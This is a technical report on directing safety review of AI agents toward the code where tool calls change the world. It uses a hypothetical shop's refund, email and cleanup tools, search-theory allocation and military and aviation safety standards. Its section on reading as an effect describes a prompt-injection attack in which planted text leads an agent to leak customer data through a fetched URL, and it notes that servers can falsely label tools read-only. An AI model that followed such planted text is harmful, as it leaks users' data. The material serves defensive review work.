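# Directing safety review toward the points where AI systems act on the world

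## How an AI agent's output becomes an effect in the world

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it move money, delete records or send messages. In a safety review, reviewers look for faults in the agent that could cause harm. They rarely have time to read everything with equal care, so they have to choose what to examine most closely. One possible rule is to spend more time on code that causes lasting effects than on other code.

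Suppose an online shop has handed its customer support to an agent with four components. A log viewer displays records of what the shop's systems have done. A document retriever fetches documents such as delivery terms and product manuals. A refund-and-email tool refunds customers and writes to them. A cleanup job deletes old records from the shop's database. The shop is invented, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a similar example of a support worker, human or AI, who can give refunds and whom some customers will try to deceive.

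### One refund, step by step

The model itself only produces text. Engineers call the software around it the harness: it offers the model tools, checks permissions, carries out requests, retries failures and keeps logs. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven agents, put it as a sum: an agent is a model plus a harness. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, is stricter and requires four things: a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, some management of what the model gets to see, and at least one control that doesn't rely on the model's obedience. (Researchers also use "harness" for the scaffolding that runs a model through a benchmark. That is a different thing.)

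A customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived broken. The harness sends the message to the model with a list of tools, giving each tool's name, description and the form its arguments must take. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, its documentation for developers building on Claude, the model receives only this information and, later, the tool's result, not the code behind the tool. If the refund tool also emails the customer but its description omits this, the model has no information about the email before it calls the tool.

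The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run a function with specific arguments. The request does not itself change anything outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents a format in which the request contains an identifier, the tool's name and an object with the inputs. Here the tool is the refund function, and the inputs are an order number and 40 dollars.

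The first harness code to handle the request is a parser, which turns the text into values that a program can use. If the request is incomplete, the parser can turn it into one that looks valid. For example, a request to delete records older than five years, cut off before the age limit, might become a request to delete records of any age. For this reason, Pi, one of the agents in Barbaste and colleagues' study, does not run any tool call from a reply that hit the length limit.

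The permission check comes next. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a harness may check permissions, apply policy rules, validate the arguments or ask a human to review the call. Harnesses differ greatly in how much of this they do. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has four layers. Written rules sort commands into allowed, forbidden and needing approval. Hooks let outside programs block a call. Another language model reviews calls that would otherwise go to the user, and a timeout or garbled verdict counts as a refusal. Finally, a sandbox limits which files and network addresses the command can reach. Pi, by contrast, runs its built-in tools unconditionally, with all the permissions of the person who started it. The reason given in its documentation is that users would mistake a partial sandbox for a real boundary. The shop might have a single rule that refunds above $50 need human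 approval.

If the call passes the permission check, a dispatcher runs the function. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, has a minimal dispatcher. Its `execute_actions` function passes each of the model's requests to `env.execute`, which calls `subprocess.run`, the Python function that starts a command on the computer. In the shop, the refund function looks up the order, builds a web request and sends it to the payment company. The line that sends it is an actuation point, a place in the code where a call changes something outside the program. A code path is the sequence of functions that leads from the model's reply to that point, in this case the parser, permission check, dispatcher and refund function. The refund tool has another actuation point, the line that passes a message to the mail server, which a reviewer who stopped at the payment would miss.

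The function an agent calls is often in someone else's program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard that lets these programs, called servers, offer tools to agents. Its specification allows the model to find and call tools by itself, but recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. Anthropic runs web search and web fetching on its own machines, so an organization that uses these tools has no execution code of its own to review for them.

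*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, distinguishes between sending a request, the change that the remote service commits, and the effect that the task called for. At the payment company, the intended effect is one refund of $40. If the company pays the refund but the confirmation gets lost on its way back, the harness registers a timeout and tries again, and the customer gets $80. The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label on the request that lets the service recognise a repeat. With two commercial models, plain retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 58% of trials. When Sah and colleagues made every service in the test recognise repeats, the same two models produced no duplicates in 960 trials. The test used mock services with one fault per run, but the difference came entirely from code outside the model.

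When a confirmation arrives, the harness puts it in a result block with the original request's identifier, or flags an error, and sends the conversation back to the model. The model then either requests another tool or ends the loop by writing its answer to the customer.

### What a later action can put right

A reversible effect is one that a later action can undo exactly. A compensatable effect cannot be undone, but a later action can offset it, as a refund offsets a wrong charge. An irreversible effect cannot be undone or offset without unacceptable expense or effort.

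Reversibility and compensation are older ideas than language models. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces reversibility to classical AI planning, where an action counts as reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. Compensation comes from sagas, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987 as a way of running long database transactions in which each step has a counterpart that makes up for it if a later step fails. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies both ideas to agents. It defines an action *a* as reversible if doing *a* and then some action *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. An action is compensatable if it has no exact inverse but some further action leads to a state the user can accept, and irreversible if no such action exists or its cost is prohibitive.

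They conclude from this that once an agent has taken a wrong action, improving the model can't make the action easier to repair; only different tools can, such as tools that save a copy first. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it bears on where review effort should go. A better model could still take fewer wrong actions, and how often deployed agents do anything irreversible is a separate, empirical question.

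People who accept the definitions still disagree about how to classify examples. Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as irreversible, while Sah and colleagues label a cross-border wire transfer compensatable. Much of the disagreement comes from unstated assumptions about the setting. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, try to make those assumptions explicit with a five-class scale, shown here with cases from the shop.

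| Class | What recovery takes | A case in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Reading the delivery terms in the shop's own files |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Overwriting a private note, with the old text saved |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a limited, known cost | Charging a customer twice |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Locking a colleague out of an account |
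| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Emailing one customer's address to another |

R3 has no counterpart among the three basic classes. Whether an R3 effect counts as irreversible depends on how much cost the shop will accept.

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the actor has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. Suppose a bug in a cleanup job deletes a shop's table of orders. The deletion is reversible if the shop has a complete backup that it has practised restoring, and the operator can restore it alone before anyone outside notices. If only an administrator at the hosting company can restore the backup, the deletion falls into R3. If there is no backup, it is irreversible. The code is the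 same in all three cases, so a reviewer who reads only the code can't tell which class applies.

The backup has to be tested because undo procedures fail in ways that are easy to overlook. Waghmare and Sufi tried several. In every case they ran, restoring a saved copy of a file erased whatever a colleague had written since. Deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. They used small artificial cases chosen to test particular claims, so the results don't give a failure rate. But the shop would face the same problem. Restoring last night's backup would bring back the deleted orders but, if done carelessly, would also erase this morning's.

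The class labels should not be treated as measurements. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools using AI-suggested ratings, the resulting labels matched the project's draft labels for only 75. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it. General-purpose tools such as a command shell are even harder to label because a single tool can do almost anything.

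### Reading as an effect

Restoring a backup can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address once a stranger has read it. Deleting the message may limit how many more people read it, and an apology or a payment may soften the harm, but the stranger still knows the address. This is why Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even where the sender can delete the stored message. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensatable, since a correction can follow. That seems right for an email with the wrong delivery date, but not for one containing somebody else's order history.

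A tool labelled "read" can also affect the world, though less obviously. MCP lets developers attach hints to their tools, including `readOnlyHint`, which marks a tool that doesn't modify its environment. A tool that fetches web pages qualifies as read-only under this definition, and Zhai and colleagues also treat fetching a page as leaving the world unchanged. But to fetch a page, the harness has to send its URL to the server, and a URL can carry data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can plant text that induces the model to request a URL on the attacker's site containing, say, a customer's email address. The attacker then reads the data in the site's logs, and the user may notice nothing. Restricting agents to a list of trusted sites doesn't fully prevent this, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI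 instead lets its agents load a URL automatically only if an independent web crawler has already found that exact URL in public.

Waghmare and Sufi have some evidence that the label matters in practice. They took 2,158 recorded agent runs from two benchmarks and worked out where different approval rules would have stopped the agent to ask a human. In 29 runs, they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. Requiring approval before every write would have stopped 18 of these attacks. Also treating web fetches as possible disclosure, once the session had read data, would have stopped all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, this would have added only nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. The result is narrow because the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 29 are a selection from 47 successful attacks, and nobody reran the agents with the rule in force.

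The class of the shop's document retriever depends on what input its code accepts. It has no channel to the outside if it accepts only file names in the shop's own store, but it can disclose whatever the model has seen if it accepts any web address. The log viewer sends nothing out by itself, but it lets the model read customer data, which the model can then send to the wrong person through the email tool or even an ordinary chat reply. The Model Context Protocol's 2026 blog post on tool annotations makes the same point about an email search tool, whose risk depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session. The post also warns that a server can attach a false hint to a tool, so a reviewer can't take "read-only" on trust.

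### What a review can examine

Reviewers of the shop's agent could study the model's behaviour by giving it invented customers, some of them lying, and counting the refunds it tries to grant. They could also read the harness and tool code, or go through the records of past runs.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes what is visible at each stage of an agent's life. Before deployment, a reviewer can inspect code and configuration but not what the agent will do with them. During a run, software can observe and block live actions, but only those that pass through it. Afterwards, an auditor can reconstruct what happened but can't recover evidence that nobody captured. For example, a log may show that the agent queried a database but omit the query. The methods also overlap, as in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), which uses run logs and evidence from the systems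 behind the tools to judge the harness.

From here on, this report focuses mainly on the harness and tool code. A reviewer can read this code line by line before anything has gone wrong, and an organization that runs its own tools can change it without retraining a model. The report discusses model tests and records of past runs where they help reviewers decide which code to read most closely.

Suppose reviewers have forty hours for the shop's four components. They could spend most of that time on the refund-and-email tool and the cleanup job, where a fault could do the most harm. They could start wherever untrusted text comes in, such as the document retriever once it can open outside web pages. Or they could start with the newest or most tangled code, where they expect the most defects, whatever that code does. Some would spend most of the hours on the model instead of the code, reasoning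 that faulty code will pay fewer wrong refunds if the model seldom requests them.

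## Theory: dividing review effort when failures differ in cost

These plans for the forty hours can be compared with a simple model that has three numbers for each component. The first is the probability *p* that the component contains a serious defect. The second is the loss *c* if the defect strikes. The third is the detection rate *k*, which measures how quickly an hour of review lowers the chance that the defect stays hidden. The model allows at most one such defect per component and assumes that a missed defect strikes exactly once. After *x* hours of review, the expected loss remaining in a component is

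*p · c · exp(−k·x)*

where exp(−*k·x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*k·x*. With *k* at 0.05, each hour removes about 5% of whatever expected loss is left. The figures below are invented, with losses in thousands of dollars.

| Component | *p* | *c* | *k* | Expected loss before review (*p·c*) | Initial loss removed per hour (*p·c·k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log viewer | 0.30 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
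| Document retriever | 0.20 | 5 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refund-and-email tool | 0.10 | 100 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Cleanup job | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 50 | 2.00 |

Without any review the expected loss is 61.3, and 50 of that comes from the component least likely to have a defect.

### The rule for dividing the hours

The exponential formula comes from the search for submarines and downed pilots. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives it from work that Bernard Koopman wrote up for the US Navy in 1946. The derivation divides the searcher's track into many short segments, each with the same small, independent chance of passing close enough to see the target. The chance of missing the target on every segment then falls very nearly exponentially with the length of the track. The model assumes that the searcher has no plan and sometimes covers the same water twice,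 which Engler calls conservative but realistic. A reviewer may likewise reread one function and skip the next, but code review may not follow the same curve.

At any moment, an extra hour on a component removes about *p·c·k*·exp(−*k·x*) of expected loss. Suppose the last hour on the cleanup job removed 0.3 and the last hour on the refund tool removed 0.8. Moving an hour from the job to the tool would then lower the total. Such swaps stop paying only when the last hour removes the same amount, λ, from every component under review. Setting the expression equal to λ and solving for the hours gives

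*x* = ln(*p·c·k* / λ) / *k*

A component whose *p·c·k* is below λ gets no hours, because even its first hour would remove less expected loss than the last hour spent elsewhere. The total budget fixes λ, which falls as the budget grows. Engler states the corresponding result for any number of sea areas, each with its own threshold. The naval problem has a single target and assigns no losses, but the derivation still holds when each probability is multiplied by a loss. Koopman (1957) published a reworked account of the allocation theory in *The Theory of Search* because the original report was confidential.

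In the shop, the cleanup job starts at 2.00 per hour and the refund tool at 0.50. The job therefore gets all the review time until its rate falls to 0.50, which takes almost 35 hours. The two then share the remaining five or so hours, and the review ends with about 38 hours on the job, 2 on the refund tool and λ at 0.44. The retriever would get review time only if the budget exceeded 107 hours, and the log viewer only if it exceeded 135.

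### What a count of findings rewards

If the reviewers wanted to find as many defects as possible, they would use the same rule without *c*. The log viewer would then come first, because its defects are likely and easy to find.

| Plan | Log viewer | Retriever | Refund-and-email tool | Cleanup job | Expected defects found | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most defects found | 14 | 18 | 8 | 0 | 0.48 | 57 |
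| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.44 | 40 |
| Least loss | 0 | 0 | 2 | 38 | 0.05 | 21 |

The first plan finds nearly ten times as many defects as the last but removes only about a tenth as much loss. A manager who judged auditors by how many defects they found would reward the team that removed less loss. Under the least-loss plan, the audit would find no defects about 95% of the time.

A review that finds no defects is still evidence that fewer remain. In *Interpreting a Successful Testing Process*, Stoelinga and Timmer show how to calculate the risk left after software passes its tests. They define risk as the expected weight of the remaining faults, weighting each fault by severity, and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each fault. Applied to the cleanup job, their formula lowers the probability of a defect from 5% to about 1.2% after reviewers spend 38 hours and find nothing.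 They also give an algorithm for choosing the tests that leave the least risk. In their small example of a drinks machine, the best pair of tests removed about twice as much risk as the pair they had used to illustrate the calculation.

Testing researchers have long known that finding more failures does not always make software more reliable. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared two ways of testing. In debug testing, testers look for inputs likely to cause failures, while in operational testing they draw inputs at the frequencies of real use. Frankl and colleagues judged both by how often the program would still fail in use after programmers had fixed everything the tests exposed.

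In one numerical example from Frankl and colleagues, a program has one large problem that affects 1% of uses and five small ones that affect 0.1% each. The target is a program that fails in no more than 1% of uses, and each testing method gets six tests. If the debug tester has a 50% chance of hitting each small problem, debug testing exposes at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for operational testing. But it reaches the target only 4% of the time, compared with 6% for operational testing. Debug testing does give a slightly lower average failure rate, and it would always reach the target if the tester were certain to hit all five small problems. Finding many failures is therefore compatible with good results but doesn't establish them. In the worst case, which they call the "debugger's nightmare", testers keep finding and fixing failures that hardly ever occur in use.

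The optimum that Frankl and colleagues find is much like Koopman's. With one test to run, the best method concentrates on the problem that causes the most failures in use, and as the number of tests grows, it spreads out to problems that cause fewer. But they measure a problem's importance only by how often it makes the program fail, and they say in a footnote that they leave consequences aside. By that measure, a cleanup job that wipes the orders once a year matters less than a log viewer that misprints a date every day.

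Costs fit into the same framework. The expected cost of failure is the sum, over all inputs that fail, of each input's frequency in use times the cost of failing on it. Testers can estimate this from a sample of inputs. They needn't sample at the frequencies of real use, as long as they correct for the difference when they average the results. The estimate has the least variance when they test each kind of input in proportion to its frequency, times its cost of failure, times the square root of its probability of failing. Suppose the refund tool runs ten times as often as the cleanup job, but a failure of the job costs ten times as much. If the two are equally likely to fail on any given run, they should get equal numbers of tests, whereas testing by frequency alone would give the refund tool ten times as many. This rule is for measuring the expected cost, though, and a different plan may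 do more to reduce it.

*Incorporating varying test costs and fault severities into test case prioritization* makes the same correction to a metric for ordering tests. It replaces a score for how quickly a sequence of tests finds faults, because that score applied only when all tests cost the same and all faults were equally severe.

### How much the estimates matter

The shop's 38 hours depend heavily on setting the loss from the cleanup job at 1,000. If the loss were 100, the same rule would give the job 12 hours and the refund tool 28. If it were below about 39, the job would get none. The loss could plausibly differ tenfold depending on whether the shop has a working backup.

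Overestimating or underestimating a loss is expensive. If reviewers plan for a loss of 100 and the true figure is 1,000, they leave an expected loss of about 35, where the best plan would have left 21. If they plan for 1,000 and the true figure is 100, they leave 11 instead of 7. The proportional damage is nearly the same, but in dollars the underestimate costs three times as much. This favors erring upwards when in doubt, but only mildly, because the extra review hours are taken from the refund tool.

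The loss *c* also enters the formula only when multiplied by *p*, the probability of a defect. A tenfold error in either one therefore distorts the plan by the same amount, so there is little reason to trust one estimate more than the other.

Suppose reviewers think *c* is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000. Since the remaining loss is proportional to *c*, they should plan with the average, 550, which gives the cleanup job 31 hours. They would do better to learn the true value before dividing the hours, which would lower the average remaining loss from 15.6 to 14.1, about as much as five more hours of review would. Testing the backup may well take less than five hours.

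### Hard components, shared causes and attackers

The detection rate needs as much scrutiny as the loss, since reviewers find some kinds of defect much more easily than others. Suppose the cleanup job is so tangled that its *k* is 0.004, a tenth of the original figure. The rule then divides the forty hours about equally between the job and the refund tool. This leaves 51 of the original 61.3, and no other allocation leaves less. High stakes alone are therefore a poor reason to keep reviewing code when reviewers are unlikely to find its defects.

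The shop could change the software or its surroundings instead. A tested backup that cut the loss from 1,000 to 100 would lower the job's expected loss from 50 to 5 without any review. Even at the original detection rate, 38 hours of review lowers it only to 11.

The exponential curve also assumes that the first hour on a component is the most productive. de Guenin (1961) wrote in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* that this assumption suits many military searches but has definite drawbacks elsewhere, and extended the theory to other curves. The assumption probably fails in code review when a component is complicated, because reviewers must understand it before they can find anything. Suppose the cleanup job takes ten hours to understand, after which the original detection rate applies. With a budget of 12 hours, the reviewers should spend all of it on the refund tool, but with 13 they should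 spend all of it on the cleanup job. Spending a few hours on every component can therefore be almost useless for the one that matters most.

Stoelinga and Timmer assume that faults occur independently, admit that this is strict, and leave dependence to later work. Correlation between defects matters when a loss depends on a combination of them. It doesn't change the expected total when losses simply add up, because averages add whether or not the events are related. Suppose a disastrous deletion, with a loss of 1,000, requires defects in both the cleanup job and the permission check, each with a probability of 0.05. If the defects are independent, the chance of having both is 0.0025 and the expected loss is 2.5. If one programmer's misunderstanding causes both, so that they always occur together, the chance is 0.05 and the expected loss is 50.

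Correlation between defects also makes a fixed review plan wasteful. In the simple model, once reviewers find a component's one defect, they can spend its remaining hours elsewhere. If the same programmer wrote the cleanup job and the refund tool, a defect in the cleanup job is a reason to spend those hours looking for a similar mistake in the refund tool.

A failure may also begin in one component and do its damage in another. The parser deletes nothing, but if it drops the age limit from a deletion request, it can cause the cleanup job's whole loss. A reviewer could more easily miss this with the retriever and leave its loss at 5. Suppose a defect in the retriever would let text planted on a web page trigger a wrong refund or email, causing a loss of 100. The retriever's loss is then 105 and its *p·c·k* is 2.1, slightly above the cleanup job's. The rule would give the retriever 12 hours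 instead of none, and the cleanup job 28. Much of the apparent conflict between directing review toward untrusted input and weighting it by consequence therefore disappears once reviewers count losses along the whole code path. Tracing those paths takes time, which the model leaves out.

Attackers change the problem again because they choose where to strike. In *Discrete Search Allocation Game with Energy Constraints*, Hohzaki, Iida and Komiya study a searcher who divides effort across an area while a moving target picks a path to avoid detection. In a simple version for the shop, the attacker sees the review plan and picks the component with the largest remaining expected loss. The reviewers should therefore minimize that largest loss, starting with the worst component and reviewing it until its remaining loss matches the next worst. With the original figures, all forty hours go to the cleanup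 job, which lowers its remaining loss to 10.1, just above the unreviewed refund tool's 10.

The change from the earlier plan is only two hours, so under these figures weighting by loss already protects fairly well against an informed attacker. The plan that finds the most defects does badly because it does nothing to reduce the cleanup job's loss of 50. Spending no hours on the log viewer would also be safe if its total expected loss is really 0.3. But an attacker has reason to look for components whose loss the reviewers have underestimated, such as a retriever rated at 5 that can really cause a loss of 105. A thief also gains from a false refund but usually not from a deleted order table, so the shop's losses are an imperfect guide to what a thief will target. And an attacker may exploit a defect the day they learn of it, even if ordinary customers would trigger it only once in ten years.

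### When irreversibility adds to the loss

So far, the cleanup job has been given review hours because of the size of its loss, and irreversibility has mattered only by making that loss large. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced an argument that irreversibility should count for more, applied to decisions about developing land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with two periods. An owner can preserve or develop a tract in each period, can't reverse development, and learns what each choice is worth only at the start of the second period.

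The shop faces the same choice with its old records. Suppose deleting them would save 10 in storage costs, now or a year from now. There is a 10% chance that a legal dispute will make them worth 80 during the next year, and otherwise they are worth nothing. On average, keeping them for good is worth 8 and deleting them now is worth 10. Waiting is worth more than either, 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 10 = 17, because the shop can keep the records if the dispute arises and delete them if it doesn't. The difference of 7 between waiting and the better of the two immediate commitments is the option value, also called quasi-option value.

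In general, the value of information is the average result of the best choice made after learning the facts, minus the best average result available before learning them. Fisher shows that it can't be negative, because choosing with the facts does at least as well on average as choosing without them. The argument doesn't require risk aversion. A shop that would go bankrupt from a loss of 1,000 has a separate reason to weight the cleanup job above its expected loss.

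The important case for a reviewer is a bug that deletes the records before the shop has decided. The bug replaces a position worth 17 with one worth 10, so the right loss to enter for *c* is 7. Comparing only the averages would instead give a gain of 2, because the lost position would be valued at 8. Irreversibility therefore justifies a weight above the naive expected loss. But if the estimate of *c* already includes the value of being able to decide later, adding an irreversibility premium would count that value twice.

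The option value also depends on learning. If the shop would know no more in a year than it does now, waiting would be worth 10, the same as deleting at once, and the option value would be zero. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that in Arrow and Fisher's case the information arrives with time, whatever the owner does to the land. This is often not true of agents. If the shop can only learn how the cleanup job misbehaves by running it, it learns nothing by leaving the job switched off, and a trial on copied records would be more useful than a delay. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that the option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole, and that some of the conclusions need changing when development can be partial. The shop could similarly let the job delete a few records at a time.

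Waiting can do irreversible harm too. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate policy, where acting early commits money that can't be recovered and acting late allows irreversible warming. Deleting old customer records may likewise destroy evidence the shop will need, but every month the shop keeps them is another month in which the agent could email them to a stranger. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't determine which mistake deserves more of the reviewers' attention.

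There is also little evidence on how large option values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In a survey of 158 people about a lake in Iowa, the value of being able to wait and learn came to more than 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water. Neither result transfers to software. The shop would struggle to defend a flat surcharge on everything irreversible, and would use its time better by asking what it still hopes to learn about its old records and what it would do differently once it knew.

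## Safety standards and risk-based testing: what engineering practice shows

The allocation rule from the previous section requires the probability of a defect in each component, and the shop would have to guess most of these. Engineers who build weapons and aircraft have the same problem. Their safety standards for software mostly leave out the probability and base the amount of review on how much harm a failure could do.

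### How MIL-STD-882E grades software

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) covers defense systems from design to disposal. It defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. For software, it replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over the hardware, on the grounds that the chance of a single function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be estimated from past failures.

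Engineers first list the functions whose failure could contribute to a mishap and trace each one to the module that implements it. They then put the worst plausible mishap into one of four severity categories. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. By cost alone, a mishap is Critical from $1 million up to $10 million, Marginal from $100,000 up to $1 million, and Negligible below that. Reversibility is an explicit criterion only for environmental damage. Significant damage is Catastrophic if it is irreversible and Critical if it is reversible.

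Next, the engineers assign each function a software control category, according to how directly it controls the hazard and what could still stop it. The category and the severity together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, shown in the last four columns.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no planned way to detect a fault and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
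| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant safeguards in both cases | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator needn't act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
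| 5, no safety impact | None of these | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the "level of rigor", the minimum analysis and testing required for the function. At index 1, the program must analyze requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the analysis of code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of design. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further once safety engineers have confirmed the rating. Only three of the twenty cells have index 1, so only those three require code analysis.

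This is the closest established precedent for giving code more scrutiny because it acts. But the software's degree of control changes the index much more when the possible mishap is severe. In the Catastrophic column, the index goes from 1 for autonomous software to 3 for software that only informs an operator. In the Negligible column, it is 4 for both. Software that only supplies information but could contribute to a catastrophe gets as much analysis as autonomous software that could cause a Marginal mishap.

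The matrix sets minimum tasks rather than dividing a fixed budget. If a program leaves out the required tasks, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. Under this rule, reviewers who ran out of time at the shop would at least have to record what they had skipped and get someone to take responsibility for it.

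### The shop's agent in the matrix

The standard was written for physical hardware, so applying the matrix to the shop means treating its database and payment account as the hazardous equipment. The losses assumed earlier were $1 million for the cleanup job, $100,000 for the refund-and-email tool, $5,000 for the document retriever and $1,000 for the log viewer.

| Component | Severity | Control category | Index |
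|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup job | Critical | 1, if it deletes records with no chance to intervene | 1 |
| Refund-and-email tool | Marginal | 1, for emails and for refunds that need no approval | 3 |
| Document retriever | Negligible | 4, if it reads only the shop's own files for staff | 4 |
| Log viewer | Negligible | 4 | 4 |

The order is much the same as in the plan that left the least expected loss. The boundaries between categories are crude, though, and the shop's figures fall on two of them. If the cleanup job could lose $900,000 instead of $1 million, it would become Marginal, its index would go from 1 to 3, and nobody would have to analyze its design or code. Under the allocation rule, the same change would shorten its review by only about an hour.

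The shop could also lower the index by changing the software. If deleted records spent a week in a holding area, where an independent program checked them against the age limit, the job would be semi-autonomous and its index would be 2. The Department of Defense prefers such changes to warnings and training. Its order of precedence is designing the hazard out, design changes, engineered safeguards, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. Human approval alone wouldn't put large refunds in category 3, because that category requires redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition, and a clerk's approval is only one safeguard.

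Category 4 fits an agent badly because it is defined for cases where an operator decides what to do with the information. The shop's retriever passes text to a model that can call the refund tool without human review. If the retriever can load outside web pages, it could lead to the $105,000 loss estimated earlier, so it would be reasonable to treat it as autonomous and give it an index of 3, the same as the refund tool. By the same reasoning, the parser that can drop an age limit belongs at index 1 with the cleanup job.

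This reading is consistent with the standard. Its software guidance calls for thorough analysis of functions that contribute to mishaps indirectly, for example by processing safety-significant data. Its definition of a safety-critical item also includes anything engineers add to mitigate a Catastrophic or Critical hazard, which would cover the shop's permission check. The precedent therefore supports reviewing not only the line of code that deletes the records, but also the path to that line and whatever is supposed to block it.

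An optional appendix applies a similar idea to defects that reviewers have found. A defect is high risk if it can lead directly to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap or leaves no working independent interlock to prevent one. The risk is serious if one interlock or human action remains, medium if two remain, and low if three remain. A team with a long list of findings can use this ranking to decide quickly what to fix first, provided the safeguards are independent.

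### Where the AI model fits

Analyzing the code that runs a neural network reveals little about what the network will do. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) conclude that a learned function at index 1 probably can't fully meet the standard's requirements. Their study for the US Navy uses a hypothetical pair of robots that deliver hazardous packages. Delivering a package to the wrong person counts as Catastrophic. Satellite navigation guides each robot most of the way, then a neural network takes over to recognize the recipient in camera images.

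One recommendation is to make the learned function less autonomous. With enough independent safeguards to reach control category 3, a function with Catastrophic potential has an index of 2 and no longer needs code analysis. This approach is sound if the safeguards work, but it could be used to escape the hardest requirement on paper. In the shop, the learned part is the model, and the safeguards are harness code that reviewers can read. A hole in the permission check would put the model back in category 1, so reading the harness carefully matters more when the model is hard to analyze.

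Official guidance has lagged behind. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, noted that revision E had no guidance on AI. The Air Force had drafted a revision F in January 2021, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on AI and machine learning "woefully lacking", but the draft's criticality matrix and index for AI were unfinished. The Pentagon issued a Change 1 to revision E, which GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) dates to September 27, 2023. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in a Pentagon briefing titled *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that the change supported a plan for reducing civilian harm. By October 2024 a working group had listed 62 gaps in the standard, and revision F still needed the group's recommendation and a council's approval. Individual services have started their own work, including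 an effort at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command that Mutuel (2024) outlined in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*.

### Aircraft software and the need for separation

DO-178C is a guidance document for aircraft software, and the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts conformance with it as one way to meet its airworthiness rules. The document has five software levels. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a study of its reasoning, explain that the level depends on the worst effect that anomalous software behavior could have on the aircraft. Each level comes with a set of objectives, which are results that developers must demonstrate, such as that the program complies with its high-level requirements. For some objectives, the person who verifies an item must be someone other than the person who produced it. Rapita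 Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives these totals:

| Level | Failure condition | Objectives | Objectives that need independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Ansys' *What is DO-178C* lists 30 independent objectives at level A instead of 33, but the pattern is the same. Levels A and B have nearly the same number of objectives and differ mostly in who does the checking. The number drops much more between levels C and D. Level D requires developers to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, and level C adds objectives for the software's architecture and its more detailed, low-level requirements.

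DO-178C has no equivalent of the control category. If a display that misleads the pilot and a program that moves the rudder could each bring down the aircraft, both are level A. The standard is therefore a precedent for weighting review by consequence, but not for giving code extra weight because it acts.

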